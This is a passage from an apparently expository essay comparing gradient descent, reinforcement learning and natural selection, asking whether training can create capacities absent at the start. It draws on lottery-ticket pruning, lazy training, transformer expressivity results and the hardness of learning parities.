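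Margolis and Laurence reply that such odd cases do not show that nobody learns a concept in the ordinary case, just as penguins do not show that birds cannot fly. At the symposium, much of the disagreement came to be about the word "learning", and Laurence eventually accepted Fodor's use of it. He insisted only that the concept was not innate and that acquiring it was nothing like getting it from a kick in the head.

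A disagreement about expressive power remains, because Margolis and Laurence hold that a person with a new primitive can think thoughts that no combination of her innate concepts would express. On Perfors's argument, both sides could be right. The process that produced ZEBRA would have produced a different symbol if the animal had been a giraffe, and the range of symbols it could ever produce depends on how it works. The person's expressive power has grown relative to the concepts she was born with, but not relative to everything that her way of acquiring concepts could ever yield. Nobody can say exactly what belongs to either set for a child. An engineer can specify both sets much more precisely for a neural network, because its designers decided how many weights it has and how they are connected.

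### Three kinds of absence

Perfors points out that a neural network's architecture and learning rule define a hypothesis space, though people often believe that such networks start with very few assumptions. In a network of fixed size, that space already contains every possible setting of the weights, just as the space of what a typewriter can produce contains every English document. Training only moves the network from one setting to another within the space. So if "no variant has this capacity" refers to the whole search space, it is true of a network only when no setting of the weights would give it the capacity. But the network has only one setting at a time, and the others don't affect what it does. Most complaints that a model lacks some capacity are about how hard it is to get from the present setting to a better one.

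To say exactly what is missing, we first need a test that decides whether a system has the capacity. For multiplying long numbers, the test might be to give the right product for at least 99 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of 20-digit numbers. A system can then fall short in three different ways:

- The capacity is *not expressible* if no setting of the system's parameters would pass the test.
- It is *not reachable* if the training procedure, from its starting point and with its data and budget, would not arrive at a setting that passes.
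- The behaviour is *not sampled* if the system, as it now stands, does not produce it even once within the number of attempts that training allows.

No training can reach a capacity that is not expressible, so unreachability is interesting only when a suitable setting exists. Training usually involves some randomness, so a careful claim about reachability also has to give a probability, such as "fewer than one run in a hundred would get there". Sampling concerns single pieces of behaviour, such as one correct answer, while having the capacity means being right almost every time.

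Suppose a network can read only the first 15 digits of each number it multiplies. Two problems that differ only in the final digit give it the same input, so it must respond to both in the same way, even though the correct products differ. No setting of its weights can pass the test, so no amount of training or reward will help, and the only remedy is to build a different network. Theorists have proved similar limits for networks whose restrictions are less obvious.

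Now imagine a second network that reads all the digits and is as large as we like. Some setting of its weights does pass, because multiplying 20-digit numbers is a finite calculation, and NAND operations can carry out any finite calculation on zeros and ones. A single unit of a network can perform NAND by outputting 1 when 1.5 − *a* − *b* is greater than zero, where *a* and *b* are its two inputs, and 0 otherwise. A person with enough patience could therefore build a multiplier by choosing the weights by hand.

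Even if some setting of a network's weights would let it multiply two twenty-digit numbers, gradient descent might not find it. Suppose engineers start from random weights and train the network on millions of problems with their answers. The last digit of a product is easy to learn because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but a digit in the middle can depend on all forty digits. If the network learns the digits at the ends and then stops improving, the capacity is expressible but this training does not reach it. Starting from the same weights, the engineers might succeed by also training the network on the intermediate steps of each calculation. The capacity would then be reachable by the second procedure but not by the first. A claim that a network "can't learn to multiply" therefore needs to specify how it was trained.

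Suppose a language model already writes out long multiplication step by step. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 products of single digits, followed by many additions. If the model gets each product right 97.72 per cent of the time, independently, and makes no other mistakes, it will get the whole answer right about once in 10,000 attempts. If its accuracy on each product rose to 99.9 per cent, it would get the whole answer right about 67 per cent of the time. At the lower accuracy, the model almost never produces a correct answer, although it already has most of the skill needed to do so.

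A correct sample gives reinforcement learning something to reward, but it does not show that the model has a general capacity. A program that prints four random digits whenever someone asks it to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers is right once in 10,000 attempts on average. That is as often as the hypothetical language model, but the program cannot multiply. Rewarding one of its lucky answers could at best make it repeat that answer to that question.

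A capacity may still be reachable even if none of the model's samples are correct. The lack of a correct sample is an obstacle for reinforcement learning, but gradient descent on correct examples written by someone else does not require the model to produce any correct answers first.

### Why "never sampled" depends on a budget

A language model normally gives every possible next fragment of text a probability above zero. Unless its operators set the sampling program to discard unlikely fragments, the model therefore has some chance of producing any text that fits within its length limit, including the correct working of a multiplication. So when people say that a model never produces a correct answer, they can only mean that nobody would see one in a given number of attempts.

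How likely they are to see one follows from simple arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For the model that multiplies correctly once in 10,000 attempts, *p* is 0.0001. Without any change to the model, the chance of at least one success rises from about 0.16 per cent in 16 attempts to 9.7 per cent in 1,024, 50 per cent in about 6,900, and 95 per cent in about 30,000.

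How one counts the budget also matters. Sixteen attempts at a single problem will almost certainly produce nothing to reward. But if a training run includes a thousand such problems, with 16 attempts at each, there is about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. That success might raise the model's accuracy on other problems a little, which would make the next success more likely, as in cumulative selection.

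The formula also shows how little a string of failures proves. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that chance would fail that many times in a row one time in twenty. Even the search of 8.4 trillion ancestral bacteria, which found no citrate users, had only about an 8 per cent chance of finding one if Van Hofwegen and colleagues were right that about one cell in 10^14 would have the necessary mutations without selection.

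All these figures depend on *p* being the same for every attempt, and an average can hide large differences between problems. Suppose one model has a 0.01 per cent chance of success on each of a hundred problems, while another has a 1 per cent chance on one of them and practically no chance on the other 99. Their average success rates are the same, and with 16 attempts at each problem they would be hard to tell apart. With 1,024 attempts, the first model would solve about ten problems, while the second would almost certainly solve only one. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, partly because it can show such differences.

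## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of choosing among several, so the availability objection's first premise, which is about selection, may not apply to it. If it doesn't, a network might acquire capacities that no earlier version of it had.

The simplest network has one weight, *w*, and computes *y* = *wx*. Suppose it has to learn from a single example, in which *x* is 1 and *y* should be 3, so the right weight is 3. A breeder who had three such networks, with weights −1, 0 and 1, would keep the one with weight 1, because its answer is the closest. Selection would then stop, because none of the three networks is better than that one.

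Gradient descent can start from the network with weight 0. The squared error is (*w* − 3)², and its slope is 2(*w* − 3), which is −6 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next weight is 1.08, and the one after that is 1.464. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after *t* steps

*w* = 3 × (1 − 0.8^*t*),

which comes to 2.68 after ten steps and 2.97 after twenty. None of the breeder's networks had any of these weights.

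The comparison is unfair to the breeder, who could also let the best network have offspring with slightly different weights. Keeping the best of each generation would then move the weight from 1 towards 3 by cumulative selection, so both processes can reach weights that were absent at the start. But mutation changes the weight in either direction, and the breeder has to produce each offspring and measure its error to find out which changes helped. Gradient descent calculates the direction from the slope before any network with the new weight exists.

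With one weight, knowing the slope saves little, since a random change goes the right way half the time. But a random change to *n* weights typically has only about 1/√*n* of its length in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a billion weights, that is about one part in 32,000. Backpropagation, a standard algorithm, computes the slope for all the weights together, using only as much computation as a few runs of the network.

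### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Gradient descent needs a slope, and some kinds of feedback do not provide one. In the example, the squared error shows whether the weight is too high or too low, and by how much. Suppose the trainer instead marks the weight "right" if it is within 0.1 of 3 and "wrong" otherwise. At *w* = 0, a small change in the weight does not change the mark, so the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the weight at 0. The trainer could try random weights around 0 and reward any that are marked "right". But if these weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about three in a billion will be.

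Language models get both kinds of feedback at different stages. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C, and has an adjustable score *z* for each. It turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way:

P(C) = e^*z*_C / (e^*z*_A + e^*z*_B + e^*z*_C).

Suppose the right answer to a question is C, but the model gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between A and B. If the trainer supplies C as the answer, as the text does in pretraining, the error is −ln P(C), and its slope with respect to C's score is −(1 − P(C)). Because P(C) is so small, the slope is close to −1, its steepest possible value. With a step size of 1, ten steps of gradient descent raise the probability of C to more than a half, even if the model has never produced C.

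If the trainer rewards only correct answers that the model samples, the model has to produce C by itself, which it will almost certainly not do in 64 attempts. The trainer could penalise A and B, which would make C more likely by elimination. This works well with three possible answers, but a written proof has so many wrong alternatives that ruling out 64 of them would hardly help.

Reinforcement learning from rewards is therefore much closer to natural selection than pretraining is. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, cites an earlier proof that a reinforcement learning model, when its steps become infinitely small, follows the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

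d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of variant *i*, *f*ᵢ is its fitness and *f̄* is the average fitness. If *p*ᵢ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so an absent variant stays absent however great its fitness would be. Modeling training with this equation therefore assumes the first premise of the availability objection.

Supplying the answers does not fully solve the problem of availability, because somebody has to have found them. A model trained on mathematics textbooks, for example, benefits from proofs that took people centuries to discover. Also, a high probability for C on one question is not a general capacity, just as a lucky sample is not.

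### The mathematics of the two processes

Gradient descent and natural selection nevertheless have very similar equations. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, starts with a large population that reproduces without sex. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals of each type by their fitness, and then mutation spreads their offspring a little in all directions at random. Since the mutations have no overall direction, the average value of a trait changes by

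change in average = *V* × *f*,

where *V* is the variance of the trait in the population and *f* is the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. When the variance is small, *f* is practically the same as the gradient that an engineer would calculate, and *V* plays the part of the step size.

The one-weight network shows how closely selection can match gradient descent. Suppose a network with weight *w* has fitness e^(−(*w* − 3)²), so that networks with smaller errors leave more offspring. If the population has an average weight of 0 and a variance of 0.01, one round of selection moves the average to about 0.059. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would move a single network from 0 to 0.06. The population's average moved without anyone calculating a slope, because networks slightly above 0 left more offspring than those slightly below.

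Grimmer shows that a broad family of training methods, including the stochastic gradient descent used to train neural networks, faithfully simulates asexual evolution if one adds a particular kind of random noise to represent genetic drift. Adam, a popular method that carries over momentum from earlier steps, also needs a small change to its momentum term. Grimmer also describes a 2021 finding by Whitelam and colleagues that randomly mutating a network's weights and tending to keep the improvements approximates gradient descent with noise.

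Even so, two processes can fit the same equation without working the same way. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes natural selection, gradient descent and Bayes' rule with one formula, and explicitly presents it as a way of dividing any change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. Frank also points out that natural selection gets its slope and scale from a population, while a purely local method calculates them at a single setting of the parameters.

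This matters a great deal for the availability objection. When there are many traits, *V* becomes a table that records how much the population varies in each direction. A population cannot move in a direction in which it does not vary, however much fitter it would become. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) explains that plain stochastic gradient descent corresponds to a table with equal variation in every direction. Vanchurin reports that the genetic variation in real populations, by contrast, often amounts to only about a hundred independent directions, in a genome with around a billion positions. A population could therefore be stuck because it lacks a variant, where gradient descent would move freely.

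The calculation with the one-weight networks also depends on an unrealistically large supply of variants. A perfect bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.01 already includes networks with a weight of 3, which is 30 standard deviations from the average. Their share is less than one in 10^190, so no real population would contain one. Grimmer's population also has a plentiful supply, because its mutations go equally in all directions. His derivation is good evidence that evolution can do what gradient descent does when variation is plentiful, but the availability objection is about cases where it is not.

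*Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) compares evolution and gradient descent directly on a small scale, using each to train classifiers made from networks of molecules that bind in pairs. The two methods performed about equally well. No two runs ended with the same network structure, but five of the strongest links appeared in most of the gradient descent solutions, while evolution behaved like a more random search.

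### Cumulative selection or a pool of starting patterns

Two recent proposals would count gradient descent as selection outright, but they disagree about where its variants come from.

Arthur holds that cumulative selection does not require a population. A single system is enough if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the recent ones. He thinks stochastic gradient descent meets these conditions. Engineers calculate each slope from a random sample of the training examples, which makes the steps partly random. States with a small error last longer because the slope is gentler there. In the one-weight example, the first step is 0.6 and the tenth is only 0.08. Because the step size is small, each state is close to the last and so lasts about as long.

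Arthur admits that the variation is not completely random, since the gradient biases it. He compares this to selective breeding and sees little harm in counting a biased search as cumulative selection. That may be reasonable if the aim is to classify processes of change, but a breeder chooses the parents and then has to take whatever mutations arise, whereas gradient descent determines the change itself. In the one-weight example, nothing about the run was random because there was only one training example, and the weight still approached 3. If we still call this selection, the objection's first premise, that selection acts only on existing variants, is no longer true.

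Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argues that in a neural network, by contrast, all the variation is present at the start. A large network begins with random weights, which form a huge number of patterns. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that help to reduce the error and weakens the others until the network settles. This happens only once, because the network cannot generate new variation on top of what it has learned. Erden uses this idea to explain why a network that learns a second task often loses its ability at the first. The new gradient acts on the whole network, including the patterns the first task depended on.

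In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden also rejects the kind of variation that Arthur relies on, arguing that sampling the training examples at random makes the direction of selection fluctuate slightly but does not produce new variants. Arthur would not accept Erden's process as cumulative selection. He compares filtering a fixed population to pouring gravel through finer and finer meshes, where only the smallest stones reach the bottom but no stone becomes smaller.

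If Erden is right, the availability objection applies fully to gradient descent, since training could only bring out patterns that the random starting weights already contained. Yet the one-weight network had no pool of patterns to select from, and gradient descent still took it from 0 to nearly 3. Erden could reply that large networks are different because they start with so many patterns that some are bound to be nearly right. One way to test this is to train a network only by selecting among its random parts, without altering any of them.

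### Training by removing connections

Interest in this question grew out of research on pruning, which means removing connections to make a network smaller. Frankle and Carbin (2019), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained networks to classify small images and then removed the connections with weights closest to zero. They reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained the smaller network again, usually repeating the process several times. Some subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original connections matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate when they started from new random weights.

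They called these subnetworks winning tickets. They hypothesized that a large network is easy to train because it contains so many subnetworks that at least one is likely to have lucky starting weights. This only partly fits Erden's picture of a starting pool, because the winning tickets still had to be trained, and training changed their weights. When Frankle and other colleagues studied larger networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), they often had to reset the weights to their values from slightly into training instead of the very start, so in those networks training had produced some of what made a ticket a winner.

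Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a large network with random weights and chose which connections to keep, without changing any of the weights. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, the resulting subnetwork was as accurate as a larger standard network trained in the ordinary way. Training that only selects among existing connections can therefore produce a very capable system.

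But Ramanujan and colleagues used gradient descent to find the subnetwork. They gave every connection a score, let the network use only the connections with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores using estimated gradients. They could not have found the subnetwork by testing subnetworks one at a time. A network with *N* connections has 2^*N* subnetworks, so even 300 connections allow more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe. The successful subnetwork was available at the start only in the sense that it was one of the possible combinations, as *The Tempest* is one of the texts that someone could type on Perfors's typewriter.

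Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, for any target network whose weights are not too large, a big enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same thing. To see why, suppose one of the target's weights is 0.37, and we want to match it to within 0.01 using random weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Each random weight has a 1 per cent chance of being close enough. With 459 of them, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is, and we can keep that one and remove the rest. Doing the same for every weight in the target approximately reproduces the whole network.

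For this to work, the random network has to be much larger than the target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Rajput and colleagues, 2020) gives the original requirement as a random network twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with *d*⁴*l*², where *d* is the target's width and *l* is its number of layers. For a target with a width of 100 and five layers, *d*⁴*l*² is 2.5 billion. The paper reduces the factor to one that grows only with the logarithm of *d* × *l*, by keeping several connections whose weights add up to each target weight. This requires far fewer random weights because just 20 of them can be combined into more than a million different sums.

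These results make it harder to argue that a capacity is missing from a large network's starting pool, even if training can only select from that pool. They do not show that ordinary training works by selection, since it can also change the weights. We have to look at what happens to a network's features during training to find out how much it relies on what was there at the start.

### Lazy training and feature learning

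A feature is anything a network computes from its input on the way to an answer, such as whether a photograph contains a curved edge. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied a kind of training that leaves the features almost unchanged. In some networks, particularly very wide ones with suitably scaled outputs, no weight has to move far to fit the training examples. The network then behaves almost exactly like this approximation:

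*f*(*x*; *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*₀) + Σ (*w*ᵢ − *w*₀ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ,

where *f*(*x*; *w*) is the output for input *x*, *w*₀ stands for the starting weights, and every slope ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ is calculated at those starting weights. The slopes act as a fixed set of features, and training only decides how much of each to add. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training.

Suppose a network has three units, each computing *a* × max(0, *x* − *b*), which is zero until *x* reaches *b* and then rises or falls in a straight line. The units bend at 0, 1 and 3, but the function the network has to learn bends at 2. Lazy training can make each unit's contribution larger, smaller or negative, but every function it can produce is straight between 1 and 3, so it cannot produce the bend at 2. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to change what the units compute, so gradient descent can shift the second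 unit's bend from 1 to 2, creating a feature that no unit had at the start.

If the network had thousands of units with closely spaced bends, one of them would already bend very near 2, and lazy training would work well. Lazy training is the closest real counterpart to Erden's selection from a starting pool, although it adjusts how much each feature contributes instead of keeping some and discarding others. Like pruning a random network, it cannot create the right part, so it relies on starting with a huge number of parts.

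Whether practical networks are lazy is an empirical question. Chizat and colleagues found that image classifiers common at the time performed worse when forced to train lazily, which suggests that feature learning was responsible for a good part of their success. Feature learning also seems to help transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Don't be lazy* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that some common rules for adjusting the training settings as a model gets deeper leave its layers close to lazy. The paper's own rule, which keeps every layer learning features, made training 12 to 34 per cent more efficient than the best earlier rule. Laziness is a matter of degree, and engineers can reduce it by choosing different settings.

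If a network learns features, the absence of a suitable feature at the start is poor evidence that the network will lack one after training. But gradient descent can create the feature only if there is a slope to follow. Suppose the only unit that could supply the bend at 2 starts with its bend at 5, and every training example has an *x* below 5. The unit then outputs zero for every example, and a small change to *a* or *b* doesn't change the error. Both slopes are zero, so the bend stays at 5 however long training lasts.

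## Capacities that a network cannot express or that gradients cannot find

The unit whose bend was stuck at 5 could have learned to bend at 2 from a better starting point. Some capacities are harder to get, either because no setting of the network's weights provides them, or because such a setting exists but the slopes contain almost no information about where it is.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

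A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every fragment of the text, using the numbers from the layer below. It can do this for all the fragments at once, which makes transformers quick to train on parallel hardware. But the fixed number of layers limits how many steps a calculation can take one after another.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone repeatedly swaps two of the cups. The network reads the list of swaps and has to answer immediately where the ball is. Following the ball takes one step per swap. A faster method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and about twenty for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers cannot use this method on lists of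 every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Anything it computes can also be computed by a circuit of threshold gates, which check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1. The circuit needs only a fixed number of layers, and its number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. It includes multiplying long numbers, so the theorem does not rule out a network that multiplies.

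The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. This is generous, since real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than anyone could use in practice. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer without intermediate steps put them inside TC⁰.

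However, nobody has proved that the five-cup problem is outside TC⁰. It is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If the two classes are equal, some shallow method could track the ball. Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples also depend on unproved conjectures. For instance, transformers cannot solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

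The theorem is also about a single network that must be correct on inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the inputs are short. A model with a few dozen layers may well have enough for the ten rounds that 1,024 swaps require. To show that a particular model cannot express a capacity, a critic would have to specify an input length and show that the model has too few layers for it.

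### How writing out the steps enlarges the class

The five-cup problem becomes easy if the network can write down the ball's position after each swap. A few layers are then enough to work out each new position from the last one and the next swap. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Because the network reads each step before it writes the next, a longer chain allows a longer sequence of calculations without more layers.

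Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t* the number of fragments that the model writes before its answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they showed that

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps. CoT(*t*) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing *t* tokens before answering. Every problem in TIME(*t*) is also in CoT(*t*), and a Turing machine can solve every problem in CoT(*t*) in roughly *t*² steps.

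| Fragments written | For *n* = 1,000 | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Only problems that need very little memory; nobody has found a concrete problem where the steps help |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Anything that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
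| Any power of *n* | | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier fragments) and a slight change to how each layer rescales its inputs. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. The claim that a chain of length *n* adds anything depends on the conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues for transformers with fixed precision, in which a chain of thought replaces layers that the network would otherwise need.

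Whether a model with fixed weights can express a capacity therefore depends on how it is allowed to answer. It may fail a test that demands an immediate answer but could pass if allowed to work through the problem first. But these theorems only prove that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them by hand. For one very simple task, there is a good explanation of why training usually doesn't find such weights.

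### Parity and the missing slope

In the parity task, the input is a string of *n* bits, and a secret subset of the positions determines the answer. The answer is "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. For example, if the secret positions in a four-bit string are the first, third and fourth, then 1011 is odd and 1110 is even. The learner sees labeled examples and has to work out how to label new strings.

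A small network can represent any parity. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, build one by first adding up the bits in the secret positions, giving those bits a weight of 1 and the others 0. If the total is *s*, three units can check whether it equals a particular even number *e*:

max(0, *s* − *e* + ½) − 2 × max(0, *s* − *e*) + max(0, *s* − *e* − ½).

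This is ½ when *s* equals *e* and 0 when *s* is any other whole number. Adding the results for every even *e* gives ½ if *s* is even and 0 if it is odd. With 30 bits there are 16 even numbers to check, so 48 units are enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks several times wider than this on randomly chosen parities. The networks did worse as the number of bits increased, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

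To see why, write the answers as +1 and −1. Let *h*(*x*) be the right answer for input *x*, and *p*(*x*) the network's output. If the error is half the squared difference between them, averaged over all inputs, the slope for a weight *w* is

average of *p*(*x*)*g*(*x*) − average of *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is ∂*p*/∂*w*, the rate at which the output rises with the weight. The first average would be the same whichever positions were secret. Only the second, which measures how strongly *g* correlates with the right answers, contains any information about the target.

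Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parity of the first bit agrees with the parity of the first two bits only when the second bit is 0. In geometrical terms, the 2^*n* possible parities are all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of *g*'s correlations with all of them add up to no more than the average of *g*². Their average is therefore no more than that divided by 2^*n*. Adding this up over all the weights gives

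variance of the gradient across possible targets ≤ *G*² / 2^*n*,

where *G*² is a bound on the average of *g*², added up over all the weights.

There are 1,073,741,824 possible parities of 30 bits, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most *G* divided by the square root of that number, or about 0.00003 × *G*. If the engineers estimate the gradient from 1,000 random examples, the sampling error can be around 0.03 × *G*, a thousand times larger. Reducing the error to the size of the target-dependent part would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs. With 100 bits, the target-dependent part is at most about a quadrillionth of *G*, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits.

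The bound holds for any architecture, so adding layers or units does not remove the difficulty. A larger network may have a larger *G*, but *G*² would have to double with each extra input bit to offset the growing number of parities.

Parity is hard for gradient descent because a nearly correct solution is no more accurate than guessing. A learner that has found 14 of 15 secret positions, and gives the parity of those 14, is right only half the time. In the Avida experiments, the populations rewarded only for EQU faced a similar problem, since most of the parts they needed brought no reward by themselves.

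Each example gives an equation about which positions are secret, and slightly more than 30 random examples are almost always enough to identify those positions. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can then find them in roughly 30³, or 27,000, steps. Gradient descent fails because it averages over the examples, which hides the information in each one.

### How far the proof goes

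The small variance alone does not prove that training must fail, so theorists also assume that the learner receives each gradient with a small error. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that an earlier version of the proof works only if these errors follow certain adversarial patterns, which ordinary rounding errors need not follow.

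Training on one example at a time may also escape the limit. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Each gradient depends on the answer for a single example, so averaging has not yet removed the information about the parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had suggested that gradient descent could learn parities efficiently if someone who didn't know the secret positions chose the starting weights carefully enough. Kim and Suzuki cite a later proof by Abbe and Sandon that neural networks can do this with stochastic gradient descent.

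Parity illustrates how reachability depends on the training procedure. Networks that start from ordinary random weights have failed to learn it in practice, and the variance argument explains why. But a different start could make parity reachable with the same data and the same rule for changing the weights.

### The corresponding limit for evolution

Evolution faces a similar limit in a mathematical model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) describes an organism as a function *r* that responds to its conditions, such as the levels of various proteins in a cell. For each set of conditions *x*, there is a best response *f*(*x*), which is either +1 or −1. The organism gains a point when its response is right and loses one when it is wrong, so its average performance is

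Σ *f*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) × *D*(*x*),

where *D*(*x*) is how often those conditions occur. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those whose performance is detectably better. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any target in the class, from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow only as powers of the number of conditions.

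Valiant proved that evolution can learn simple conjunctions when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose the best response is +1 when proteins 1 and 4 are both present and −1 otherwise. An organism that always responds with +1 has an average performance of −½. A mutation that makes it respond with +1 only when protein 1 is present raises this to ½, and a second mutation that also requires protein 4 raises it to 1. Each mutation improves performance by itself, so selection can accumulate them.

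Parities have no such path, since every wrong subset has an average performance of exactly 0. Valiant showed that evolving an arbitrary parity would take either a population or a number of generations that grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman showed that the classes evolvable in this sense are exactly those that can be learned using correlational statistical queries, as *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) sets out. In such a query, the learner chooses a function and finds out approximately how strongly it correlates with the target. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence still holds when the target changes during evolution.

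The average of *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*) in the slope formula is a correlation of this kind. Gradient descent on the squared error, with slightly inaccurate slopes, therefore gets the same sort of information about its target as evolution does in Valiant's model, so for parity, at least, it hardly matters whether gradient descent counts as selection.

Feldman's result has weaker implications for what real organisms can evolve. It proves that for every learner of this kind, *some* evolutionary process does as well, but the mathematician can design the mutations to suit the task. Biological mutations are not designed, so the useful intermediate variants may not occur.

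### When gradient descent does learn parities

The variance bound depends on the number of possible targets, so it is much weaker when the secret subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target can be as large as *G*/64, about 500 times the limit when any subset is possible.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen network designs on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination they tried, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in a fifth or more of the runs. In most designs, accuracy stayed close to chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

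Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think this isn't blind luck. In a million runs of one task, none finished much sooner than usual, whereas random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network received. During the long flat period, the weights on the secret bits were already growing.

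A network with a single unit shows where the signal comes from. Suppose the inputs are 31 bits, written as +1 or −1, and the right answer is the parity of two secret bits, which is their product. The unit computes max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₃₁*x*₃₁), and every weight starts at 1. With a suitable measure of error, the slope for each weight depends on how well a majority vote of all 31 bits predicts the right answer multiplied by that weight's bit. If the bit is secret, this product is just the other secret bit. Otherwise it is the parity of three bits, which the vote predicts much less well. The slopes are about 0.072 for the secret bits and 0.0025 for the rest, so they identify the secret bits before any training, even though a single unit of this kind cannot compute the parity.

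With a larger secret subset, the vote has to predict the parity of more bits in both cases, and the gap becomes harder to detect. The number of candidates also grows quickly, with about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100. Barak and colleagues' results therefore show that networks can learn parities of a few bits in practice, but the results don't extend to arbitrary parities. They also show that a network can be learning even while its accuracy curve is flat.

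Larger parities can become learnable if the target gives credit for smaller ones. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of several bits is simply their product. Consider the target

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

A network that outputs 0 has an average squared error of 3 on the three-term target. Learning the first term reduces the error to 2, the second to 1 and the third to 0. If the target were *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone, outputting *x*₁ would raise the error from 1 to 2. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call functions like the three-term target staircases, and have shown that certain networks can learn them by building each term on the last. Learning the lower terms helps the network reach the highest one, much as rewards for simpler logic functions helped the digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues evolve EQU.

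Valiant suggests that evolution as a whole works in a similar way. In what he calls "evolvable target pursuit", a population moves through a series of targets, each of which is evolvable because of the environment and what earlier stages happened to produce. This would explain how complex organisms can exist despite the limit on a single stage. A particular capacity might still not evolve, since nothing ensures that the right series of targets will occur.

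### Supervising the intermediate steps

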